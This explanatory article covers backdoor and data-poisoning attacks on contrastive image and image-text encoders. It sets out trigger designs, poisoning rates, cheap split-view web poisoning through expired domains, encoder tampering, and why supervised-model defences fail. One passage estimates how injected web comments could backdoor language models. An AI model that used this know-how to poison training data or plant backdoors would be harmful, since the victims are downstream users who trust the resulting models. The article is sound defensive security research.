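# Why backdoor attacks on contrastive learning are hard to defend against

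## Contrastive learning, backdoors and what a defender can see

Contrastive learning trains a model to turn images or text into lists of numbers by comparing examples. It needs no class labels (such as "cat" or "truck" for a picture), so it can learn from pictures and captions gathered in bulk from the internet. An attacker can slip altered examples into the training data, or publish a doctored model, to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries a particular pattern. Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, found that the many defences built for ordinary classifiers often fail on contrastive models. The explanation depends on how contrastive models learn and which parts of the process a defender can inspect.

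### How an encoder learns without labels

An encoder is a function $f$ that maps an input $x$ to a vector $f(x)$, the input's embedding. Li and colleagues write an ordinary image classifier as $h = g \circ f$, where the encoder $f$ extracts features and a classifier $g$ turns those features into a class. Supervised learning trains both parts on labelled examples, whereas contrastive learning trains only $f$. Anyone who later wants to sort images into classes (the downstream task) adds $g$, often a small classifier fitted to a modest labelled set. Needing fewer labels saves a lot of money. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) cites an estimate of several million dollars for labelling ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

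Contrastive learning uses pairs instead of labels. The image-only version randomly alters each photograph twice, a step called augmentation. SimCLR, the method introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), crops and resizes the picture, distorts its colours and blurs it. Two altered versions, or views, of the same photograph form a positive pair, while views of two different photographs form a negative pair. Training pulls the embeddings of positive pairs together and pushes those of negative pairs apart.

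Two photographs of different dogs therefore form a negative pair, and no label identifies both as dogs. Their representations still tend to end up close together, because the encoder has to rely on features that survive cropping and recolouring, and dogs share many of those. A pattern that an attacker adds to many pictures can become a shared feature in the same way.

The usual training objective is the InfoNCE loss, which goes back to *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). For one view $x$ it is

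$$\ell(x) = -\log \frac{\exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(f(x), f(x^+))/\tau\right)}{\exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(f(x), f(x^+))/\tau\right) + \sum_{x^- \in \mathcal{N}_x} \exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(f(x), f(x^-))/\tau\right)}$$

Here $x^+$ is the other view of the same photograph, and $\mathcal{N}_x$ is the set of negatives, the views $x^-$ of other photographs. The function $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles, and −1 for two that point in opposite directions. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity.

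The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the true partner among a set of candidates. InfoNCE is thus the ordinary cross-entropy loss of a classifier that picks out the partner. Suppose a view has similarity 0.9 with its partner and 0.1 with a single negative. At $\tau = 1$, the partner gets a probability of 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. At $\tau = 0.1$, the probability is above 0.999 and the loss is close to zero, so training is driven mainly by negatives that are nearly as similar to the view as its partner is. The loss for one picture also depends on which other pictures are among the candidates.

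The main methods differ in where they get their negatives, if they use any. SimCLR takes them from the rest of the batch, the examples that one training step processes together. MoCo, from *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019), keeps a queue of embeddings from earlier batches, computed by a second encoder whose weights slowly follow those of the first. BYOL, from *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020), uses no negative pairs. Instead, one network learns to predict the embedding that another network gives to a different view of the same picture. BYOL is therefore not strictly contrastive, but Li and colleagues study it as a contrastive method alongside SimCLR and MoCo.

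### Images and captions

Image-text contrastive learning replaces the second view with a caption. Its best-known product is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained at OpenAI on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. Take a batch of $N$ pairs, and let $v_i$ and $t_i$ be the embeddings of the $i$-th image and the $i$-th caption, each with length 1, so that the product $v_i^\top t_j$ is their cosine similarity. The loss, in the form that *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) sets out, is

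$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(v_i^\top t_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(v_i^\top t_j/\tau)} + \log\frac{\exp(v_i^\top t_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(v_j^\top t_i/\tau)}\right]$$

The left-hand term is the InfoNCE loss for matching an image to its caption among $N$ candidates, and the right-hand term is the loss for matching a caption to its image. Each batch holds $N$ true pairs and $N^2 - N$ false ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, which gives about a billion false pairs per step. The temperature was learned during training. Their only augmentation was a random crop, so CLIP's training disturbs a coloured or finely textured pattern less than SimCLR's does.

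CLIP can classify images without an added classifier, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", embeds the descriptions with the text encoder, and assigns an image to the class whose description embedding is closest to the image's embedding. The user can also ignore the text encoder and train a small classifier on the image embeddings. If that classifier is linear, it is called a linear probe.

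### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoor responds to a trigger, which may be a small patch or a faint change spread over the whole image. The attacker picks a target class $t$. A perfectly backdoored classifier gives $h(x^\star) = t$ for every triggered input $x^\star$ and the correct class for every clean input. Real attacks fall short of this, and two metrics measure the gap. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class, and clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. An attacker wants both to be high, since a model that performs badly on clean inputs invites inspection. An ASR is hard to interpret without the number of classes, because random guessing would reach 10% with ten classes and 0.1% with a thousand.

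The definition fits an encoder awkwardly because an encoder outputs vectors and has no target class until somebody attaches a classifier or a set of descriptions. The attacker changes where triggered images land in the embedding space. In a CLIP model, Carlini and Terzis found that two random clean images typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.1. After they poisoned 0.01% of the training set, two images with the trigger had a similarity of 0.78. Whether such a shift leads to a wrong answer depends on what comes after the encoder. Some of their backdoors worked against zero-shot classification but failed against a linear probe, and they did not explain the difference.

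An adversarial example also makes a model err through a change to the input, but the attacker searches for a change that fools the model without tampering with the model itself. In a backdoor attack, the attacker chooses the pattern first, and the model learns to respond to it during training.

*Better Safe than Sorry* (2023) distinguishes two attacks that poison CLIP's training data. A targeted attack aims at one particular test image, while a backdoor attack puts the trigger on random images and pairs them with captions of the target class. The targeted attack needs far fewer poisoned samples. On Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned web images, Carlini and Terzis needed three poisoned samples to get a chosen image misclassified 40% of the time, and about 300 for a backdoor with an attack success rate of 50%.

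### Two ways in

In data poisoning, the attacker contributes altered samples and somebody else unknowingly trains the encoder on them. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who has a small number of images from the target class but does not know the model or the training method. Carlini and Terzis describe an attacker who can supply both images and captions but cannot access the downstream data or control how others use the encoder. The main constraint is how many samples the attacker can alter. Earlier attacks on supervised models needed poisoning rates that would mean altering a million images in CLIP's training set, which Carlini and Terzis dismiss as unrealistic.

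The attacker's other option is to release a tampered encoder. Many people prefer to download an encoder rather than train one. Even the fairly small CLIP models of Carlini and Terzis each took roughly 100 GPU-hours to train on 3 million images. An attacker who trains the encoder can choose the data and the loss freely, and doesn't need to hide a few bad samples among clean ones. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) assumes the attacker has this full control. Its trigger is a concept that the picture already contains, so the triggered input has no added pattern to find.

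Federated learning, in which many parties train one encoder without pooling their data, combines the two situations. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) describes attacks in which a malicious participant corrupts the shared encoder through its local training.

### How practical it is to poison the web

Much of the older literature assumed that the attacker could get samples into the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how to do this and what it would cost. The maintainers of large image-text datasets such as LAION-400M do not distribute the images because of cost, privacy and copyright. They publish a list of web addresses with captions, and users download the images themselves. Domain names expire, and whoever buys an expired one controls what its addresses return.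 A user may therefore train on different images from those the maintainers indexed. The paper calls this attack split-view poisoning.

At 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, by spending $60 a year on domains. COYO-700M, a similar dataset, was already vulnerable on the day of its release, when $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of it. The researchers bought several domains from each dataset they studied, served error messages instead of images, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned.

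An attacker who buys domains cannot edit the captions, because those are stored in the published list, so they must find addresses whose captions already suit the attack. To test whether this was enough, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, and trained a CLIP model on it. The attack changed the class of the chosen image 60% of the time.

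That result is for targeted poisoning. A $60 backdoor is plausible, but they did not train one at this scale, so we can only extrapolate from smaller tests. In Carlini and Terzis's earlier backdoor experiments, 300 poisoned samples worked about equally well in a dataset of 50,000 and in one of 3 million, which suggests that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share. If so, 40,000 images would be ample. But with 75 poisoned samples, the effect weakened once the dataset passed a million. LAION-400M is also more than a hundred times larger than any dataset in those experiments, and the attacker in them chose the captions.

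Carlini and colleagues did not find anyone using the method. In Conceptual Captions, only one domain had changed both its owner and its images, and it belonged to a domain squatter serving advertisements. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M either, but they checked only a few thousand of the roughly four million domains with altered images.

Maintainers can block split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a fingerprint that changes with any alteration to the file. Six of the datasets now have hashes. However, checking them also excludes many harmless images. Of the 2.9 million Conceptual Captions images still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched the originals, because websites resize and re-encode their pictures for innocent reasons. A matching hash also shows only that the image is the one the maintainers indexed, so an image that already contained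 a trigger at that time will pass the check.

More recent work has added little on image-text data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) calls web-scale poisoning "increasingly practical", but it relies on the same research into expired domains. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) provide new measurements in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, but for language-model text. They estimated how often a comment posted on a public web page would end up in a training set. Of 181,857 crawled pages, 3.4% had comments; 71.9% of injected comments survived text extraction; and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters. Together, these rates imply that an attacker would succeed on about 0.13% of pages. Earlier work found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor a language model. To get that many, an attacker would have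 to post on roughly 200,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting. Graf and colleagues only simulated the posting, and their figure does not transfer to image-caption pairs, which go through different filters.

### Where the defender stands

A backdoor passes through several parties between the raw data and the finished application. A data curator assembles the training set, and a pretrainer trains the encoder on it. An encoder downloader takes the weights, the numbers set by training, and uses them for a downstream task. The user of an embedding service sends inputs to someone else's machine and gets vectors back, without ever having the encoder.

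Someone who downloads a model may not be able to inspect its training data. Radford and colleagues released CLIP's weights, for example, but OpenAI did not release the training set, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023). An open dataset may not fully solve this, because the images a downloader fetches later may differ from those the pretrainer used.

The lack of class labels causes defenders the most trouble. Several defences for supervised models sort the training data by class and look for anomalies within each class. When Li and colleagues tried one of these on contrastive learning, they had to assume that labels were available. Whoever holds the training data usually has no class labels for it. Downstream users have labels for their own tasks, but they usually haven't seen the training data.

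| Defender | Training data | Weights | Class labels | Incoming inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data curator | Yes | No | No; captions at most | No |
| Pretrainer | Yes | Yes, throughout training | No; captions at most | No, unless it also runs the encoder |
| Encoder downloader | Rarely | Yes | Only for its own downstream task | Yes |
| User of an embedding service | No | No; only the returned embeddings | Only for its own downstream task | Yes, its own |

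## How a trigger is tied to a target without labels

In supervised learning, an attacker can put a trigger on a picture of a truck and label the picture "dog" so that training connects the two. Contrastive learning on images uses positive pairs instead of labels. Training associates whatever the two halves of a pair contain, so the attacker needs the trigger and the target class to appear in the same pair. With image-only data, the attacker has to rely on random augmentation to create such a pair, whereas with image-text data the attacker can write the caption, which is already half of the pair. An attacker who tampers with a finished encoder can change its embeddings directly, without using pairs.

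### A trigger that appears on one class only

In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) tested an attack known as SSL-Backdoor. They pasted a small coloured square at random positions on about 650 pictures from a single target class, such as Rottweilers. These poisoned images made up half of the target class and 0.5% of ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The team then trained encoders on the data, fitted a linear classifier to a few clean labelled images, and pasted the square on the validation images.

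Their explanation is that the square looks almost the same wherever it appears, while dogs vary a lot, so the square is an easy feature for matching two views of a picture. During training, it also appears only alongside Rottweilers. The encoder therefore learns to treat the square as part of what a Rottweiler looks like, and at test time it encodes a picture with the square as if it showed a Rottweiler, even when there is no dog in it.

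Saha and colleagues counted false positives, the triggered images that the classifier wrongly assigned to the target class. With BYOL, the average over ten target classes was 1,442, compared with 15 for a clean encoder. The validation set has 5,000 images, so the attack success rate was about 29%. By the same calculation, the rate for MoCo v2, an updated version of MoCo, was about 9%. BYOL's rate varied widely by target class, from 6% for a vacuum cleaner to 74% for a gas mask.

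The trigger has to appear on images from only one class. When Saha and colleagues scattered it over random images from every class, accuracy on triggered images fell by only about five points, even with ten times as many poisoned samples. The attack also seems to depend on comparing views. In their tests, the same poison barely affected two older methods that don't pull two views together: Jigsaw, which learns by reordering image tiles, and RotNet, which learns by recognising rotations. This evidence is only suggestive, because both methods produced much weaker encoders, with a clean accuracy of about 20%.

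SSL-Backdoor became much less effective with MoCo v2 when Saha and colleagues put the trigger in only one view of each poisoned image. False positives fell from 461 to 52. This is evidence against the idea that the attack works when a crop removes the trigger from one view, so that the encoder has to match the trigger in the other view to the dog. The attack probably weakened because the triggered view still showed the dog, so the encoder could match the two views by the dog and ignore the trigger. If so, the encoder learns a trigger only when the trigger helps it match the views, either because both views contain it or because one view contains little else that is useful.

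Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, designed their attack, CTRL, to get the trigger into both views. Random crops often leave out a small patch. When the researchers fixed SSL-Backdoor's patch in one corner, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, was about 11%, close to chance. CTRL's trigger is a faint repeating pattern over the whole image, so every crop contains some of it. The attacker still adds it only to images of the target class.

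They explain the effect with a simplified model. Let $a$ be the embedding of a clean image of the target class and $b$ the embedding of the trigger. Suppose the encoder simply blends the two, so that a poisoned sample gets the embedding $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha b$, where $\alpha$ is the trigger's share, between 0 and 1. Write $a'$ and $b'$ for the same embeddings in the second view. The similarity that training tries to raise is then

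$$\big((1-\alpha)a+\alpha b\big)\cdot\big((1-\alpha)a'+\alpha b'\big) = (1-\alpha)^2\,a\cdot a' + \alpha(1-\alpha)\,\big(a\cdot b' + b\cdot a'\big) + \alpha^2\,b\cdot b'$$

The middle term on the right-hand side measures the similarity between the trigger and the target class. Raising the sum tends to raise this term, so the embeddings of triggered images and target-class images begin to overlap. This overlap is the entanglement that hinders later defences. Real encoders blend features only approximately as the model assumes, and training could also raise the sum through the other terms, so the expansion shows that there is a pull between the trigger and the target class but not how strong it is.

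With 1% of the data poisoned, CTRL succeeded 62% to 85% of the time on CIFAR-10, depending on the training method, and 20% to 39% of the time on ImageNet-100. In the same tests, SSL-Backdoor succeeded 33% to 53% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 6% to 10% on ImageNet-100. The CTRL paper's headline figure of 99% requires a much stronger trigger at test time than the one in the poisoned samples.

Augmentation can make a faint trigger less effective. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024) reports that several invisible triggers that work well on supervised models work less well on self-supervised ones, because they resemble augmentations such as random greyscale and colour changes. Contrastive training makes an encoder insensitive to such changes.

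Without labels, the attacker also has less precise control over which class a triggered image is assigned to. Saha and colleagues poisoned Rottweiler images in the full 1,000-class ImageNet, and the five classes that gained the most false positives were all dog breeds. In CTRL's tests, when an encoder was poisoned on "truck" but the downstream task had no truck class, triggered images were classified as "bus" and "pickup truck". The trigger moves an image into a region of the encoder's feature space, and the label for that region depends on the downstream classifier.

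### Pairs made by cropping

*Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduces CorruptEncoder, an attack that places a cut-out object from the target class and the trigger in separate parts of an unrelated background picture, so that some pairs of random crops show the object in one view and the trigger in the other. Training then pulls the representations of the two views together. The encoder can't rely on the object in the triggered view because it isn't there, which may be why this attack succeeds where the one-view test of Saha and colleagues failed. Cutting the object out of its original photo also keeps the encoder from tying the trigger to the scenery in that photo.

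The attacker needs very few pictures of the target class. SSL-Backdoor and CTRL used hundreds, but Zhang and colleagues used three, which they recombined into 650 poisoned samples. Their attack success rates ranged from 72% to 96% across four downstream tasks.

Removing random cropping from the augmentation cut the attack success rate from 90% to 2%, but it also cut the encoder's clean accuracy from 61% to 31%. With cropping as the only augmentation, the attack still worked 69% of the time. A defender cannot simply remove cropping, because the step that makes the attack possible also contributes most to the encoder's accuracy.

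In *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025) point out that a trigger can still fail at test time, because it appears on a picture of something else, such as a panda, whose features may outweigh it. Their attack, Noisy Alignment, puts the trigger on an unrelated picture like the panda and joins it to a picture of the target class, say a dog. When one crop falls on each half, training pulls the triggered panda's embedding toward the dog's.

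Let $u$ be the embedding of a target-class picture, scaled to length 1, and $v$ the embedding of the triggered panda. Split $v$ into a part along $u$, of size $\alpha$ (a new use of the letter), and a remainder $v_\perp$ at right angles to $u$. Then

$$\cos(v,u) = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + \lVert v_\perp \rVert^2}}$$

If $\alpha$ stays at 0.5 while the length of $v_\perp$ falls from 0.87 to 0.29, the cosine rises from 0.5 to 0.87. Chen and colleagues treat raising $\alpha$ and shrinking $v_\perp$ as two separate goals, and argue that earlier poisoning attacks pursued only the first. The cosine depends only on the ratio of $\alpha$ to the length of $v_\perp$, so these are one goal described in two ways. Still, the description shows why a trigger that resembles the target class may not be enough, since the encoder also has to stop responding to the panda.

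With 0.5% of ImageNet-100 poisoned, Noisy Alignment succeeded 65% of the time against SimCLR, 71% against BYOL, 85% against MoCo v2 and 97% against SimSiam, a simpler relative of BYOL. The attack uses about one target-class picture per poisoned sample, far more than CorruptEncoder uses.

Zhang et al. and Chen et al. both re-ran earlier attacks for comparison and got sharply different results. The table gives attack success rates on ImageNet-100, using MoCo v2 and a 0.5% poisoning rate unless otherwise noted.

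| Attack | Original paper | Re-test by Zhang and colleagues | Re-test by Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | About 9% | 5.5% | 50.9% |
| CTRL | 20–39% (SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam; 1% poison) | 28.8% | 1.1% |
| CorruptEncoder | 96.2% | – | 55.1% (an enhanced version) |

Differences in the experiments explain some of this. Chen and colleagues' augmentations included Gaussian blur, which removes fine patterns and was not part of the original CTRL experiments. When they dropped the blur on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, CTRL's success rate rose from 22% to 81%. Zhang and colleagues used a stronger version of CTRL's trigger. The jump for SSL-Backdoor is harder to explain. The two re-tests used triggers of different sizes, and the original results varied widely between target classes. An attack's success rate therefore depends on the training recipe as well as the attack, so ranking attacks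 by results from different papers means little.

Training without labels did not protect the encoders in these tests. When Chen and colleagues trained a supervised model on SSL-Backdoor's poisoned images with their true labels, the attack succeeded 25% of the time on ImageNet-100, about half as often as it did against MoCo v2, which trains without labels.

### How rare the trigger can be

It would be natural to expect a trigger that appears in one image out of ten thousand to form only a weak link with its target. In theory the link need not be weak. An encoder that minimises the InfoNCE loss perfectly gives two views a similarity that tracks how much more often they occur as a pair than chance would produce:

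$$\frac{\mathrm{sim}(f(x), f(x'))}{\tau} = \log\frac{p(x,x')}{p(x)\,p(x')} + \text{constant}$$

*DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting triggered images, states this relation without the temperature. $p(x,x')$ is the probability that training draws $x$ and $x'$ as a positive pair, and $p(x)$ is the probability of drawing the view $x$ at all. A ratio of 1 means the two views are paired as often as chance predicts.

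The example that follows is a toy calculation made for this explanation and comes from none of the papers. Let dogs be the target class and make up 10% of the images, and let all the poisoned samples be dog pictures, forming a share $q$ of the whole dataset. Each view of a poisoned sample shows only the trigger half the time and only the dog otherwise, independently of the other view. Treat all views of dogs as alike. A random view then shows the trigger with probability $q/2$ and a dog with probability $0.1 - q/2$. The first view shows the trigger and the second a dog with probability $q/4$. The ratio is

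$$\frac{p(\text{trigger},\text{dog})}{p(\text{trigger})\,p(\text{dog})} = \frac{q/4}{(q/2)(0.1 - q/2)} = \frac{0.5}{0.1 - q/2}$$

The ratio for the trigger and dogs is about 5.3 at 1% poison and about 5.0 at 0.01%, so a hundredfold cut in the poison hardly changes the ideal association. However rare the trigger is, when one view shows it, the other view shows a dog half the time, about five times as often as a random view does. For comparison, the ratio is about 10 for two views of dogs and zero for the trigger and any other class, since those are never paired.

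If the attacker instead spread the poison evenly across ten equally common classes, the trigger's ratio with every class would be about 0.5, so it would not be tied to any one of them. This is consistent with the weak effect Saha and colleagues saw when they poisoned random images.

So rarity alone does not weaken the association in an encoder that has reached the optimum, which is the case the formula describes. But a real encoder trains on a limited number of batches. A rare trigger appears in few of them and contributes little to the total loss, so training may end before the association forms. In the experiments of Saha and colleagues, SSL-Backdoor's effect had almost vanished at 0.05% poison, or about 65 images.

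An encoder's capacity is also limited. It must represent every association in the data in a fixed number of dimensions, and cosine similarity cannot go below −1, so it cannot match the logarithm of zero. Chen and colleagues planted several backdoors in one encoder and found that the attack success rate fell from 97–98% with two target classes to 93–94% with four, which they attribute to competition for capacity.

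The toy calculation also doesn't determine how the encoder will treat a triggered input at test time, which contains both the trigger and some other object, such as the panda. The views in the calculation contain either a trigger or a dog. The formula also doesn't cover BYOL, which does not use InfoNCE, even though SSL-Backdoor worked better on BYOL than on MoCo v2.

### When the caption does the label's work

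In image-text learning, the attacker is again in nearly the same position as in supervised learning. A "dog" caption on a triggered picture of a truck works much like a false label. The attacker doesn't need pictures of the target class, and doesn't have to rely on cropping to pair the trigger with the target class.

A supervised model's labels are fixed, so it can fit a false label only by changing how it treats the image. CLIP trains both an image encoder and a text encoder, so it can fit a false pair by moving the image towards the caption or the caption towards the image. Carlini and Terzis wanted to corrupt the image encoder, so they paired their poisoned images with many different captions that mentioned the target class, because moving the image is easier than moving all of those captions. They found the captions by searching the training set for the class name. The attack still worked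 despite some poor matches, such as a caption about a basketball hoop on a house when the target was "basketball".

For a backdoor, they also varied the images and put the same small patch in the same corner of each, so the patch was the only thing the poisoned images shared. A fixed corner patch had failed in the image-only tests, where cropping often removes it from at least one of the two views. With captions, the patch has to remain in only one view, since the other half of the pair is text.

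Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models at each poisoning level, because each model provides only one test of a backdoor. Their attack on captioned images reached a 50% success rate with about 300 poisoned samples, or 0.01% of the data. The image-only tests of SSL-Backdoor, CorruptEncoder and Noisy Alignment used 650 poisoned images, or 0.5% of the data. The captioned attack therefore poisoned a share of the data fifty times smaller, but used about half as many poisoned samples, so much of the apparent advantage of captions comes from its larger dataset.

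Later papers often use more poisoned data. For most of its attacks, *CleanCLIP* (2023), which proposes a defence, added triggers to 1,500 images from the same 3-million-pair collection and replaced each image's caption with one for the target class. That is five times as many poisoned images as Carlini and Terzis used to get their 50% result.

Which pictures carry the trigger also matters. Chen and colleagues trained a CLIP model on 50,000 image-caption pairs, 250 of them poisoned. The attack succeeded 87% of the time when the trigger was on pictures of the target class with matching captions, and every time when it was on unrelated pictures with the same kind of caption. The encoder may rely less on the trigger when a dog in the picture already accounts for a caption about a dog. If the picture shows a panda, only the trigger connects it to that caption. The training set was very small for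 CLIP, so the perfect score may not carry over to web-scale training.

A caption helps the attacker only if the model learns what the caption refers to. Zhang and colleagues extended CorruptEncoder to image-text data and report that it outperforms the method of Carlini and Terzis, especially when the training set contains few pairs about the target class. If there are few clean pictures of dogs, the model presumably learns the meaning of "dog" poorly, so captions containing the word are less effective at tying the trigger to dogs.

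### Moving the embeddings directly

Poisoning leaves the pairing of trigger and target partly to chance. In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) consider an attacker who has the encoder itself, either because they provide it or because they download a clean one and republish an altered version. This attacker needs a set of unlabelled images and at least one picture of the target class, called the reference, but no access to the downstream data.

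BadEncoder starts from a clean encoder and changes its weights to meet three conditions. Triggered images must get embeddings close to the reference's. The reference must stay near its original embedding, because if it drifted away from other images of its class, a downstream classifier might no longer recognise it or assign triggered images to that class. Clean images must also keep roughly their old embeddings, which preserves clean accuracy.

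The first demand can be written as a loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \cos\big(f(x_s \oplus p),\, f(x_r)\big)\right]$$

Here $x_s \oplus p$ is an unrelated image with the trigger $p$, $x_r$ is a reference image, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such pairs. Noisy Alignment tries to influence this quantity through poisoned samples, whereas BadEncoder can minimise it directly.

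Jia and colleagues tampered with an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, used it to classify traffic signs, and reported an attack success rate of 99%. Clean accuracy usually fell by no more than one percentage point. The attack also worked on OpenAI's CLIP image encoder, so an attacker can add a backdoor to a large public model without training it from scratch. However, the victim must get the encoder from an untrusted source.

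Tampering gives an attacker control over both the loss and the pairs. Chen and colleagues helped separate these two advantages by keeping the ordinary contrastive loss but feeding triggered images and target-class images into training as positive pairs. On ImageNet-100 this succeeded 96% to 99% of the time, about as often as BadEncoder, so control over the pairs was enough without a special loss. On CIFAR-10, the poisoning attack Noisy Alignment beat BadEncoder with three of the four training methods, although Chen and colleagues describe tampering as the upper bound for poisoning.

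Direct control also lets an attacker make the attack harder to defend against. Chen and colleagues' *DEFUSE* describes DRUPE, a successor to BadEncoder that makes the distribution of triggered embeddings resemble that of clean ones, and BadCLIP, which uses adversarial noise as its trigger.

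## How contrastive backdoors differ from supervised ones

Many defences for supervised models rely on two signs of poison. The model usually learns poisoned samples sooner than clean ones and gives them embeddings that form a separate cluster. Li and colleagues mostly did not find these signs in contrastive learning. They argue this is because a supervised model learns the trigger from the poisoned images and the classes from the clean ones, as two separate tasks, while a contrastive encoder has to learn both from the poisoned images. To support this, they measured how fast training fits the poison, where poisoned samples land in the embedding space, how the backdoor develops through the encoder's layers, and what happens when the trigger gets stronger.

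### The same poison under two kinds of training

To compare the two kinds of attack, Li and colleagues reduced poisoning to two steps in a framework they call TRL, for "trojan learning". The attacker chooses which images to alter, then applies a trigger to them. Attacks on supervised models often alter images from every class and give them false labels, whereas contrastive attacks usually alter only images from the target class. Li and colleagues used target-class images in both settings and kept the true labels in the supervised setting. Since the poison is the same, any difference in the result should come from the training.

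They used three types of trigger. A universal trigger is a small fixed patch. A functional trigger applies the same change to the frequencies of every image, as CTRL does. A dynamic trigger is a pattern that a generative model tailors to each image. The dynamic trigger worked poorly with true labels, so the team gave its poisoned images false ones, which departs from the matched design. They also report it only for supervised models, so the comparison covers only the universal and functional triggers.

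All the main runs used ResNet-18, a small standard image network, with 1% of the data poisoned. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (images as tiny as CIFAR-10's, in 100 classes) and ImageNet-100. The table gives attack success rates, which for the three contrastive methods were measured with the functional trigger.

| Dataset | Supervised, range over three triggers | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
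| CIFAR-10 | 31.5–99.2% | 98.3% | 61.5% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.7–99.7% | 98.1% | 82.5% | 88.8% |
| ImageNet-100 | 84.2–98.4% | 42.4% | 45.1% | 48.1% |

On ImageNet-100 the contrastive attacks failed more than half the time, so any comparison there is between strong supervised attacks and weak contrastive ones. Results on the 100-class datasets are also hard to interpret because each class makes up about 1% of the images, so poisoning 1% of the data from a single class uses up the whole class. If the team followed its stated procedure, the encoders for those datasets trained on almost no clean images of the target class. On CIFAR-10 the same rate puts the trigger on a tenth of the target class, which makes those results the easiest to interpret.

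### How fast training fits the poison

The idea that models learn poisoned samples quickly comes from supervised learning. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) reports that, for all nine attacks it tested, the loss on poisoned samples dropped much faster than the loss on clean ones in the first few epochs (passes through the training data), and that stronger attacks made it drop faster. A trigger predicts the target label by itself, while recognising a dog takes many features that vary from picture to picture.

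In Li and colleagues' supervised runs, the loss on some poisoned samples also fell almost to zero within a few epochs. The gap between poisoned and clean samples was especially large on CIFAR-100, whose classes are harder to learn. In contrastive training, the loss fell at about the same pace for poisoned and clean samples with all three methods and on all three datasets, though it was slightly lower for poisoned samples on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100. On CIFAR-10, the curves were similar with a patch trigger and with three other network architectures.

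*BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, confirms that, in most cases, supervised models learn poisoned samples quickly. But in some runs with BadNets, an early patch attack, the loss on poisoned samples fell more slowly than the loss on clean ones, and the finished models still had a high attack success rate.

The contrastive results are harder to interpret because the two losses measure different things. The supervised loss depends on the label, which a model can predict from the trigger. The contrastive loss depends only on whether two views of a picture match, and a clean picture may also have easy cues, such as an unusual colour. An encoder can therefore lower its loss quickly on clean pictures without learning their classes. The team also trained the supervised models for 20 epochs and the contrastive ones for 500, to reach similar clean accuracy, so "the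 first few epochs" are a much larger share of supervised training.

With SimCLR, the loss on a poisoned picture is almost the same whether the encoder has learned only the trigger or can tell every picture apart. The paper doesn't report this, but it can be calculated from the paper's settings. In a batch of 512 pictures, the encoder has to match each view with its partner among 1,023 candidates. An encoder that treats all the candidates alike has a loss of $\ln 1023$, or 6.93. At the paper's temperature of 0.5, an encoder that gives the partner a similarity of 1 and every other view a similarity of 0 still has a loss of 4.94. If the encoder instead responds only to the trigger in poisoned pictures, each poisoned picture gets the same embedding as the eight views of the other poisoned pictures in the batch, of which there are about four. The loss on that picture is then 4.99.

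The similar curves show that a defender will struggle to find contrastive poison by its loss. In Li and colleagues' tests, a defence that tries this did far worse on contrastive poison than on supervised poison. The curves are weaker evidence that the encoder learns class features and trigger features together.

In a further experiment, the team reintroduced labels by fine-tuning a backdoored encoder, together with a classifier, on 50 clean images per class and 50 poisoned images of the target class. The loss on the poisoned images again fell much faster than the loss on the clean ones. Li and colleagues attribute this to the labels, since fine-tuning is a form of supervised learning. That is plausible, but the encoder had already learned the trigger, which may have contributed to the faster drop.

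### Where poisoned samples land

Li and colleagues plotted embeddings in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. The poisoned samples and the clean target-class images overlapped heavily after contrastive training, but formed separate clusters after supervised training even though they had the same label. Supervised training only requires the classifier to assign both groups that label, which it can do without their embeddings being close together.

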